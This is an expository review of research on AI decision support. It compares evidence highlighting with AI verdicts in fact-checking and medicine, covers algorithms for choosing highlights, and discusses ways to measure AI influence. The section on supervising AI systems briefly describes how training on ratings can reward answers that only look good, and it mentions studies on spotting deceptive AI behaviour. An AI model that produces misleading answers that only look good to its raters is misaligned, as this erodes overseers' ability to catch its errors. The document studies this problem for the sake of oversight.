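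Jain and colleagues point out that the figures for the AI's mistakes also have a limit. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final judgement was right, but a wrong judgement can rest on sound evidence. Suppose a sentence says that 100 grams of strawberries contain more vitamin C than an adult needs in a day. The AI might correctly quote one source that gives 58.8 mg for the strawberries and another that gives 40 mg for the daily need, and still judge the sentence inaccurate. A rater who sees only the quotations can easily get it right. The study would count this as a success on one of the AI's mistakes, although nothing the rater saw was misleading. So the 64% doesn't measure how well people cope with one-sided or irrelevant quotations. To measure that, researchers would have to grade the evidence separately from the judgement.

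### Why search results and debate did not help

Raters without an assistant could already search the web, so a list of search results added little, and raters given the list still had to work out which results mattered. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the list, but this group spent the longest on each sentence, so it seems more likely that they read it and got little out of it. Raters shown quotations didn't have to find the relevant material themselves. If that explanation is right, the highlighting helped, and just giving people more material would not have worked.

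The debate gave raters two opposing cases and left them to decide which was right, so they were little closer to an answer than when they started. It kept them from over-relying on the AI, since neither verdict stood out as the AI's own. But it also showed them twice as much text as the next longest display, and some may have given up on reading it. The researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so an AI with that training might help more. Earlier studies they cite found that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, whereas the raters here could look everything up.

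### What happened as raters gained practice

To measure how accurate people and the AI could be together, the researchers collected more ratings from people who were shown only the evidence, then took a majority vote on each of the 280 sentences. The vote was right on 84.5% of them, which brought the combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%.

However, this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many raters already had practice. A later wave of experiments with raters from the same pool showed how much practice could matter.

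| Who decided the 280 hard sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| People in the first wave, unaided | 89.3% |
| People with evidence, earlier raters readmitted | 91.3% |
| Practised people, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised people with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised people with the full output, including confidence | 88.9% |

In the later wave, individual raters without help were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, slightly better than the earlier raters had been with evidence. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the full output now lowered individual accuracy to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop.

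Practice may therefore explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The number of votes per sentence also differed between waves, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. All the combined figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

The most likely reason the benefit faded is that raters had learned to find and select good evidence themselves, which the assistant had been doing for them. But the researchers compared groups at different times and didn't track each person's progress, so it's also possible that weaker raters had dropped out.

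A trial with newcomers could make such a display look more useful than it will be once they know the job, so an organisation that wants to use one for years would need to keep comparing its staff with and without it. The organisation might give evidence to new staff and later withdraw it, or improve the assistant until it finds things that even skilled people miss. The results still favour showing evidence over showing the full output, because the evidence did no detectable harm after it stopped helping.

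Decision support should also leave people able to check facts without it. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 961 people. Some judged claims using a system that guided them through evidence without giving a verdict, and others saw a summary with a verdict. Both groups immediately did much better than people who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, without the system, neither group did better than the news readers on new claims. People who had searched for evidence themselves, with only some advice on how to do it, kept a large advantage, but the researchers added that group in a second phase of the experiment, so the comparison is weaker. Withholding the verdict was evidently not enough to teach people to check facts. In the nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, by contrast, people did learn from explanations without an answer.

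### Retrieved passages or written explanations

An earlier, simpler experiment compared evidence with explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were false. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by software. Others saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had generated from the same passages, with a verdict on whether the claim was true. These verdicts were right 78% of the time.

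People were right on 73% of the claims with the passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They were faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. Accuracy differed greatly between the claims GPT-3.5 got right and those it got wrong. The table shows the two sets of claims separately for every group, including people who never saw GPT-3.5's answer.

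| Shown with the claim | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The results closely resemble DeepMind's. An explanation with a verdict helped most when it was right and did harm when it was wrong. Passages helped when the explanation was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Arguments for both answers removed the over-reliance but also much of the benefit, partly because GPT-3.5 could write a convincing case for something false. To support one false claim, it wrote that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, while in the opposing argument it correctly wrote fifth.

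Showing people the explanation with the passages was not significantly better than showing them the passages alone, and they took slightly longer. But with only 16 people in each group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

Passages helped people in Si and colleagues' study, but search results didn't help in the DeepMind study, probably because the comparison groups differed. In Si and colleagues' study, people who saw only the claim were mostly guessing, while DeepMind's unaided raters could search the web.

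The closest later test, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result with more people. In it, 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. On average, 70% of the answers were correct. Participants had the whole article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation by a language model.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
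|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people given explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers. Based on the averages, they caught about 40%, compared with about 74% for people given the whole article and 81% for people given the paragraphs. However, people given the paragraphs rejected some correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm a summary of the article.

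The test put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check whether each answer was correct, but they had instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Despite this instruction, the model's output sometimes contained an objection to a wrong answer. An AI actually instructed to look for mistakes would presumably have misled people less.

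A rough calculation suggests that, if people kept reacting as they did in these experiments, a verdict with reasons would lead to more correct answers than evidence alone once the AI was accurate enough. The threshold is about 70% accuracy in the experiment by Si and colleagues and about 74% in the other two, close to the 76% from the house-price experiment on evidence for and against. The agreement may be partly luck, and people would probably treat a better AI differently. But these thresholds fit the DeepMind result, where evidence did best on sentences that the AI got right only 60.5% of the time. Today's models are much more accurate than GPT-3.5, so evidence alone will probably help more mainly on questions that are still difficult for them.

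### Evidence next to a verdict

Many chatbots give an answer with an explanation and links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied the explanation and the links in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase for right answers was smaller than with explanations. Links to sources can therefore offer some protection against wrong answers even when the AI has already named an answer.

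People have to look at the evidence, however, and few click on links. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two source documents one click away, on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Explanations did not detectably increase over-reliance. People accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation and between 32% and 39% with one, depending on the type of explanation. But people with an explanation were less likely to open all the documents.

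This is a partial exception to the earlier findings, possibly because of the question Warren and colleagues asked. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could reject a doubtful verdict without deciding whether the claim was true.

### Supervising AI systems

Jain and colleagues chose fact-checking because false statements by chatbots are a pressing safety problem and people already find them hard to check. More broadly, they are concerned with how to supervise AI systems, which developers train partly on people's ratings of their output. If raters can't tell that an answer is false, training may reward the system for answers that only look good. The researchers want AI to help people judge this output even when it exceeds their own abilities, which they call amplified oversight. A human check is worth adding only if people catch mistakes that the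 AI misses, so it has no value if the display leads them to repeat the AI's mistakes.

Two follow-up projects that included Jain found this hard to achieve on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same division of labour on questions that ranged from science to spotting deceptive AI behaviour. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the AI's confidence poorly predicted where people would do better. On questions about deception, its confidence was uninformative. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, they improved mainly on questions where its first choice was right.

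Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, a majority of three raters was right on 36.7% of the items that one AI model got wrong. That fell to 20.6% when raters saw up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without the AI's confidence. A second method, which split each task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers, reduced the equivalent figure for another model from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both methods gave people the AI's proposed answers to choose from or edit, though neither named a single final answer at the outset.

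Shi and colleagues call evidence-only assistance a promising start but did not test it. They want researchers to try it on the AI's confident mistakes, which people never see if the system sends them only low-confidence cases. In the DeepMind study, the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone. These were more than half of its mistakes, and better evidence could not have helped raters correct them because raters never saw those sentences.

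## How should an algorithm choose what to highlight?

A few well-chosen quotations helped people in the DeepMind fact-checking study, but a list of search results didn't, so the choice of what to highlight matters a great deal. Choosing is hard because a case often has far more facts than anyone has time to read. An intensive care record may contain over a hundred items, and software can usefully mark perhaps ten. The doctor reads those and infers the rest from experience. Good highlights should therefore give the doctor an accurate picture of the whole record, including the unmarked items.

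The inputs that most influenced a model's prediction may not be the most useful ones to highlight, because the doctor may already have taken them into account. SHAP, a common method for measuring influence, divides a prediction among the model's inputs according to how much each contributed. If SHAP attributes a patient's high risk score mainly to the patient being 88, highlighting the patient's age gives the doctor no new information. A slightly abnormal blood test that barely affected the prediction could be more useful if the doctor would otherwise have overlooked it.

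### Measuring what a fact adds

Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it improves the best decision a person could make. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, adapt this idea to people who work with AI:

value added by a fact = best expected payoff using the person's judgement and the fact − best expected payoff using the person's judgement alone

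They illustrate their framework with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home loses 30 points on average and taking it loses 35, so leaving it is better. A perfect forecast would prevent both losses, so it is worth 30 points, but it is worth nothing to someone who has already seen another perfect forecast.

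The same reasoning applies to choosing an AI system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that an AI can become more accurate without becoming more useful to an expert if it improves only at things the expert already knows.

To estimate how much a fact could add to people's own judgement, a researcher needs records of what they decided without help. One statistical model predicts the outcome from those decisions alone, and another from the decisions and the fact together. If the second model supports better decisions, people weren't making full use of the fact. Guo and colleagues built this measure into a version of SHAP that highlights the inputs through which an AI's prediction adds most to a person's own judgement.

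The researchers tested the new highlights on 421 people, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Two of the six facts about each house were given meaningless names and new scales, so that people couldn't interpret them but an AI could still use them. With an AI that used these two facts, people reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only the prediction, 5.88 when they also saw SHAP values, and 6.94 when they saw the prediction with both SHAP values and the highlights. With an equally accurate AI that didn't use the disguised facts, the highlights brought no such benefit.

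The extra gain of about one point is small, and the researchers designed the task so that the AI would have something to add. All participants also saw the AI's prediction but couldn't interpret the disguised facts, so the highlights may have worked mainly by showing them when to trust that prediction.

Some of the same researchers applied the idea to written text in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to pick out findings that would improve on an existing recommendation. The model earned a reward only if its findings were in the text and made a better decision possible than the recommendation alone did. The researchers then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Participants saw each conversation and the verdict of one group of human raters, sometimes with further help.

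| Further help | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Cues that predict toxicity in general | 48.0% |
| A direct prediction from another model | 48.2% |
| Cues chosen to add to the raters' verdict | 60.9% |

The cues that best predict an answer aren't always the ones that most help a person, as the second and fourth rows show most directly. The third row supports highlighting, because the direct prediction contained at least as much useful information as the cues but still didn't help. However, the "correct" answer was the majority view of a larger pool of raters, so the cues mainly helped people notice where one group differed from the rest. This task is unusual, and the result may not carry over to diagnosis.

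The researchers also showed two physicians a version that picks findings from chest X-ray reports to supplement a model's estimate of heart trouble. Both found most of the choices sensible, but one, a cardiologist, noticed that the method had left out a patient's history of heart problems. It also discards findings that are rare in its training data, which may include ones a doctor needs to see.

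### Two ways to read a highlight

These methods measure what each fact adds, but a person may also learn something from the choice of facts. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models this mathematically. Software has all the facts about a case, X, and uses a highlighting rule, σ, to pick a set, I, of at most k facts. The person sees the values of those facts, X_I, estimates the others and makes a decision. The person knows how common each combination of facts is, and the software is designed to achieve the outcome the person wants.

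Guo and Spiess consider two kinds of reader. A naive reader uses only the facts on display:

naive belief = P(X | X_I)

This is the probability of each possible full set of facts, given the values shown. A sophisticated reader also knows the rule and asks why it chose these facts:

sophisticated belief = P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I)

The added condition, σ(X) = I, restricts the possibilities to cases in which the rule would have chosen the same facts.

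Their first example shows how much this can matter. Each case consists of two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The software may show only one number, and the reader has to estimate both. The penalty is the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the software shows the first number if their sum is odd and the second if it is even.

| Case | Number shown | Sophisticated reader's estimate | Naive reader's estimate | Naive reader's cost |
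|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Second (0) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0 | First (1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 0 and 9 | First (0) | 0 and 9 | 0 and 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 1 and 9 | Second (9) | 1 and 9 | 0.5 and 9 | 0.25 |

A sophisticated reader who sees that the first number is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the second number must be 0. The same reasoning works in every row, so this reader never makes an error. The naive reader fills in the missing number with its average and has a loss of 10.25 per case. The best rule for the naive reader always shows the second number, which varies more. That rule reduces the naive reader's loss to 0.25 but raises the sophisticated reader's from 0 to 0.25.

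With these numbers, designing for the naive reader is clearly the safer choice, but in other cases it can leave a sophisticated reader much worse off. If each number could be either 0 or 9, always showing the first would give either reader a loss of 20.25. Showing the first when the numbers matched and the second when they differed would reduce the sophisticated reader's loss to zero.

### Which kind of reader are people?

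An economics experiment without AI suggests that both kinds exist. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every other number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added some from the other side. It held back the rest. Participants knew how this worked.

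Suppose someone saw 130, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 130 and 150. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate is 110. For 60% of participants, the typical response was either to correct fully for the missing numbers or to ignore them completely. People ignored them more often when the arithmetic was harder. An on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half.

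People reading mammograms seem to make a rough version of the sophisticated inference, since they search less carefully when software has left an image unmarked. But that inference is only as accurate as their knowledge of the software's rule for marking. Physicians who used the record-highlighting system, for instance, couldn't tell why a test was unmarked. A real doctor also couldn't be expected to work out a rule like the odd-and-even one.

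### Why the best rule is hard to find

A naive reader interprets a display using only the values in it. Software can therefore consider each patient separately, work out what the reader would conclude from each possible set of highlights, and choose the set that leads to the best decision.

For a sophisticated reader, the meaning of a display also depends on which other patients would have received it. If the software switches one patient's display from "fever" to "cough", the meaning of both displays changes slightly for every other patient. The software therefore has to choose the highlights for all possible patients together.

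Suppose each patient is described by ten yes-or-no facts and the software can show at most one. There are 1,024 possible patients and 11 choices for each, including showing nothing. For naive readers, the software has to check 1,024 × 11 = 11,264 options. For sophisticated readers, there are 11 to the power of 1,024 possible rules, a number with more than a thousand digits.

Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every version of the problem in a reasonable time as it grows. A huge number of options isn't enough to prove this, since there may be a shortcut. Instead, they show that a method that always found the best rule could also solve a clustering problem already known to be NP-hard. Finding the best rule is NP-hard even when every fact is yes-or-no and the software can show only one.

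The naive problem is manageable only when k is small. With 43 facts and up to three highlights, there are 13,288 sets to check for each case, but there are about 1.9 billion ways to choose ten facts.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. A sophisticated reader who understands the highlighting rule and has accurate beliefs about the world should do at least as well, on average, as a naive reader who sees the same highlights. The naive reader's average error is therefore the upper limit for both.

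### Showing the biggest surprise

When the facts are unrelated to one another and equally important, the best rule for naive readers is to highlight those that differ most from what the reader would have guessed.

Suppose a doctor needs to know three yes-or-no facts about each patient, and the software can highlight one. The table shows a woman with a penicillin allergy and no asthma. The doctor's best guess for each fact is the share of patients for whom the answer is yes. The last column shows the squared difference between that guess and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no).

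| Fact | Share of patients | This patient | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | 50% | Yes | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
| Is allergic to penicillin | 10% | Yes | (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 |
| Has asthma | 20% | No | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |

The rule highlights the allergy, which leaves an error of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. If the software had to show the same fact for everyone, the best choice would be the patient's sex, because that is the hardest to guess on average. For this patient, that would leave an error of 0.85. Over all patients, the average error is 0.25 with the fixed choice and about 0.12 with the surprise rule.

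A sophisticated reader does better still, with an average error of about 0.09. If the software highlights only the patient's sex, this reader can conclude that the patient has neither the allergy nor asthma, since the software would have highlighted either one instead.

A surprising fact may not be relevant, however. A penicillin allergy matters a lot to a doctor treating an infection but very little to one setting a broken wrist. The rule also ignores the connections between facts. A very large house probably has many rooms and bathrooms too, so highlighting all three facts would waste space.

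### Adding one fact at a time

A greedy procedure can address both problems. The software starts with no highlights and calculates how wrong the reader's estimates would be. It tries adding each fact in turn, keeps the one that reduces the error most, and recalculates what the reader would believe. It repeats this search, taking the existing highlights into account, until it has k highlights or every remaining fact would make the reader's estimates worse.

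True information can make estimates worse when a naive reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a third of patients have only disease A, a third have only disease B, and a third have neither. Without any highlights, the doctor puts the chance of each disease at one in three. For a patient with neither, the squared error is 1/9 + 1/9, or about 0.22. If the software reports that the patient doesn't have A, the doctor's estimate for B rises to one in two and the error rises to 0.25, so the greedy procedure shows nothing.

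Stopping early can also be a mistake. If the software had room for two facts, it could report that the patient has neither disease and eliminate the error. The greedy procedure would stop before choosing either fact, because each one alone increases the error. Even if it didn't stop early, a poor first choice can keep it from finding the best pair.

### The housing exercise

Guo and Spiess tried these procedures in a simulation, without human participants, using survey data from 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. They assumed a naive reader who knew the average of each of 44 characteristics and how the characteristics were related. One was the owner's estimate of the home's market value, which the software could never show. The others included size, building type, heating and neighbourhood quality.

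Half of the error score came from the reader's estimate of the price. The rest came from estimates of the other characteristics, with more weight on those that mattered most for price. The researchers scaled the score so that a reader who saw nothing had an error of 1.

| Characteristics shown | Same list for every home | Biggest surprises | Greedy choice for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
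| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing ten highlights separately for each home cut the error by 58% compared with the best fixed ten-item list the researchers built. The simple surprise rule did worse than the fixed list because it ignored the connections between characteristics and how much each one mattered. The greedy procedure came close to the best possible choice where the researchers could check. With three highlights, its error was 0.249, compared with 0.228 for the best possible set.

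Ten highlights chosen by the greedy procedure also led to a lower error than showing all 43 characteristics. When the researchers set no limit on the number of highlights, the procedure typically stopped at 25, with an error of 0.13. They explain that characteristics with little connection to price can add noise to the reader's estimate.

A more important reason is probably that the procedure used the price itself. It chose a home's highlights by comparing the reader's resulting estimate with the home's recorded market value. If a home was worth more than its characteristics suggested, the procedure could show only the most impressive ones, which would bring the reader's estimate closer to the true value than showing all of them would.

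A real house-hunter's software wouldn't know the right price, just as a doctor's software doesn't know the right diagnosis, so the exercise doesn't show that people are better off seeing less. Using the right price to choose highlights probably also exaggerates their benefit over a fixed list, which can't respond to the price of an individual home. A fairer test would choose the highlights using a predicted price and then score the reader's estimate against the real one. A designer whose aims differ from the reader's could also select true facts that move the reader's estimate to suit the designer.

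The researchers also simulated a sophisticated reader, who draws inferences from which information was highlighted. On artificial homes generated from this reader's own beliefs about housing, its error with three greedy highlights was 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the naive reader. On the real homes, the sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive one (0.26 compared with 0.25) because those beliefs were only approximately right. Drawing inferences from the choice of highlights can therefore increase error when a person's beliefs are slightly inaccurate.

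### Facts that people misread, and people who learn

The discussion so far has assumed that the decision-maker knows what each fact implies, but real doctors may give a test result too much weight or too little. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) studied how software should choose facts for people who make such errors. In their model, the software has the correct weight for each fact, but the person makes the prediction using their own weights.

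In one example, a doctor can use up to three tests to estimate a patient's risk. Leaving out a test adds the square of its correct weight to the average error, while including it adds the square of the difference between its correct weight and the weight the doctor gives it.

| Test | Correct weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
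| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

The first test is the most informative, but the doctor overreacts to it so much that the software should leave it out. Showing only tests 2 and 3 gives an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for all three and 0.14 for none. In general, showing a test helps as long as the weight the doctor gives it has the right sign and is less than double the correct weight.

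The best choice changes if the doctor learns from experience. Suppose the doctor learns a test's correct weight after using it once. If the software shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. If it shows only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each patient after that, because the doctor never learns to use test 1. By the third patient, showing all three tests has led to less total error.

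Noti and colleagues prove that the software should choose more informative facts when the person learns faster or when the designer cares more about future cases. They also find that the software can do as well as possible by showing the same set of facts every time, so it never needs to build up from easy facts to difficult ones.

This is a useful argument against judging a highlighting design only by its first few days, but it relies on an optimistic model of learning, in which a person's weights always move towards the correct ones with practice. A doctor who rarely finds out what happened to a patient may keep the same mistaken weight for years. The early errors also affect real patients, so even a designer who cares about the long run might prefer to teach the doctor with past cases.

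### When the person knows something the software doesn't

A main reason Guo and Spiess give for highlighting facts instead of recommending an action is that doctors can combine their private knowledge with facts more easily than with a bare conclusion. They also point out that software limited to selecting existing facts can't invent one, whereas a language model writing a summary might.

In their model, private knowledge becomes another condition in both belief formulas. For a sophisticated reader, it can only reduce the average error. A designer who doesn't know what private knowledge such readers have can therefore design for one who has none, and the resulting average error is the worst case.

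This guarantee doesn't extend to naive readers, as the two-disease example shows. Suppose the software reports a disease when the patient has one and shows nothing otherwise. A naive doctor who sees nothing puts the chance of each disease at one in three, with an error of 0.22. If the doctor has already ruled out A with a private test, the estimate for B rises to one in two and the error to 0.25. The extra information makes the error larger because the doctor hasn't realised that the software would have reported B. A short note that the software reports either disease whenever it is present would solve the problem here, much as Enke's reminder helped people remember the missing numbers. Such a note would be riskier if the software sometimes missed a disease, as with the "Cancer Absent" messages on mammograms.

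A rule that is safe whatever the doctor knows can still waste space on facts the doctor already has. To avoid this, a designer needs to find out what doctors tend to know and where they go wrong. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider people who are unsure how good their own information is compared with the AI's. They show that if the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, some ways of using its predictions are guaranteed to improve decisions on average. Their result concerns predictions, but it suggests that highlights would be most useful where they counter a doctor's usual mistakes.

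Guo and Spiess's model also assumes that people give their private knowledge the weight it deserves. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, an AI's reasoning partly crowded out that knowledge. If highlights have a similar effect, a highlighting rule that looks best in the model could lead a doctor to give too little weight to what they observe in person.

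## Does leaving out the verdict remove the AI's influence?

Highlights can move a doctor towards the AI's answer without naming it, but this influence is hard to measure.

### Agreement and influence

Many researchers compare people's decisions with the answer the software computed but didn't display. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), another account of the house-price experiment, Le and colleagues say they measured "agreement" in the groups that saw no recommendation. Some of those people may have reached the AI's answer because of the evidence on the screen, while others would have given it anyway.

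Suppose someone ignores the AI and is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, while the AI is right on 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 48% of the questions and both wrong on 8%, so they will agree on 56%. In practice, people and AI often make mistakes on the same cases, which raises agreement further even when the AI has no influence on the person.

Agreement with an AI's recommendation can be a misleading measure of its influence, even when people are supposed to see the recommendation. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians often answered before the recommendation appeared. Many of those answers would have matched the recommendation even though it can't have influenced them.

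A better method is to record people's answers before they see the AI's output, then examine the cases where the AI's answer differs from theirs. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 such cases from 27 people solving visual puzzles. Each one-point increase in people's confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's.

Asking people for an answer before they see the highlights can reduce the influence that the researcher wants to measure, since people tend to stick to what they have said. Comparing people who see highlights with a group that has no AI avoids this problem, but it shows only the average influence, not which decisions changed.

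Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose a measure that uses first answers and also corrects for chance:

Influence Index = chance-corrected agreement between final answers and the AI − chance-corrected agreement between first answers and the AI

Someone who ignores the AI scores zero on the index, however often the two agree, because its two terms are then equal. The researchers applied the index to four medical studies. They count 330 clinicians in total, but the groups they describe add up to 314.

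| Task | Clinicians | What they saw | Final agreement with AI | Answers changed | Influence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 | Diagnosis, with a heat map on half the cases | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |
| Heart traces | 21 | Diagnosis, then a written explanation | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | Diagnosis and a heat map | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | Arrows and circles, with a severity score on some videos | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |

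The endoscopy study came closest to testing a highlighting design. The clinicians' final answers matched the AI's on 81% of the videos, but they had already given the AI's answer on 74% before seeing any marks and changed their answer to match it on only 7%. Because the marks appeared on a second showing of each video, some clinicians may have changed their minds just from watching it again. Replaying some videos without marks would show how often that happens.

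The knee MRI result is puzzling because the overall index is zero, even though every subgroup Campagner and colleagues report has a positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18.

A high index also doesn't mean that the AI helped. Orthopaedists with low confidence had an index of 0.46 in the X-ray study, but slightly more of their changes were for the worse than for the better. The study included only seven orthopaedists, so this is just an illustration. Campagner and colleagues record whether the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were each right, to separate good influence from bad. They also count some changes in confidence, such as a doctor becoming less sure of a wrong answer that the AI shares.

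### Discriminability and criterion

An AI can also change how much evidence people require before they say yes. Signal detection theory separates this from their ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. The hit rate is sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity.

discriminability: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

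The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The following example applies it to two doctors looking for the same disease.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discriminability (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Doctor B | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The doctors are almost equally good at telling diseased patients from healthy ones, but Doctor B needs less evidence to diagnose the disease. If each saw 1,000 patients, ten of them with the disease, Doctor A would find eight cases and raise 198 false alarms, while Doctor B would find nine and raise about 337.

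Whether Doctor B is too quick to say yes depends on how common the disease is and how much each mistake costs. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use a standard formula for the best threshold:

β = (probability of no disease ÷ probability of disease) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The doctor should say yes only when the evidence is at least β times as probable with the disease as without it. The best criterion is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′. If 10% of patients have the disease and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45, and the best criterion is about −0.47. Doctor B's criterion is then very close to ideal. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best criterion is about 1.31, and both doctors say yes far too readily.

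A lower criterion is therefore not in itself a bias. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who check AI-assisted work. It treats both over-reliance and reflexive suspicion as thresholds that don't suit the stakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that accepting advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the AI is less accurate.

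### Do recommendations lower the threshold?

Benk and Miller used these measures to look for an influence that accuracy alone might not reveal. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some sets contained words that suggested a false theme. The AI's help, which GPT-4 had generated in advance, was right 70% of the time. Everyone did ten rounds with feedback and ten without.

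The table shows how each AI group's criterion differed from that of the group without AI. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Help from the AI | Difference in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19* |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34* |
| Recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21* |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 |

Neither discriminability nor the Brier score differed significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias", whereas people who see no recommendation keep the same standard of evidence as people without AI.

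The data don't fully support the claim about people without a recommendation. Their criterion was not significantly different from that of the group without AI, but that doesn't show the two were the same. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the full shift found with a plain recommendation.

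The researchers don't report a direct comparison between the group that saw only the evidence and the groups that saw a recommendation. They would need one to show that leaving out the recommendation protects people's standards. By a rough calculation, the gap between evidence alone and a plain recommendation is 0.10, with a standard error also of about 0.06 if the groups were about the same size, so it could easily be chance. The gap between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is 0.25, which is too large to attribute to chance. On this measure, the experiment therefore supports highlighting over a recommendation with an explanation, but it doesn't settle whether highlighting is better than a plain recommendation.

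The lower criterion may not have been harmful either. The group without AI had a criterion of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If their discriminability were 1, for instance, they would report only about a quarter of the real themes. If real themes were common, a lower criterion would have been an improvement. The direction of the shift may also depend on what the AI recommended, since an AI that seldom said "present" might have made people more reluctant to say it.

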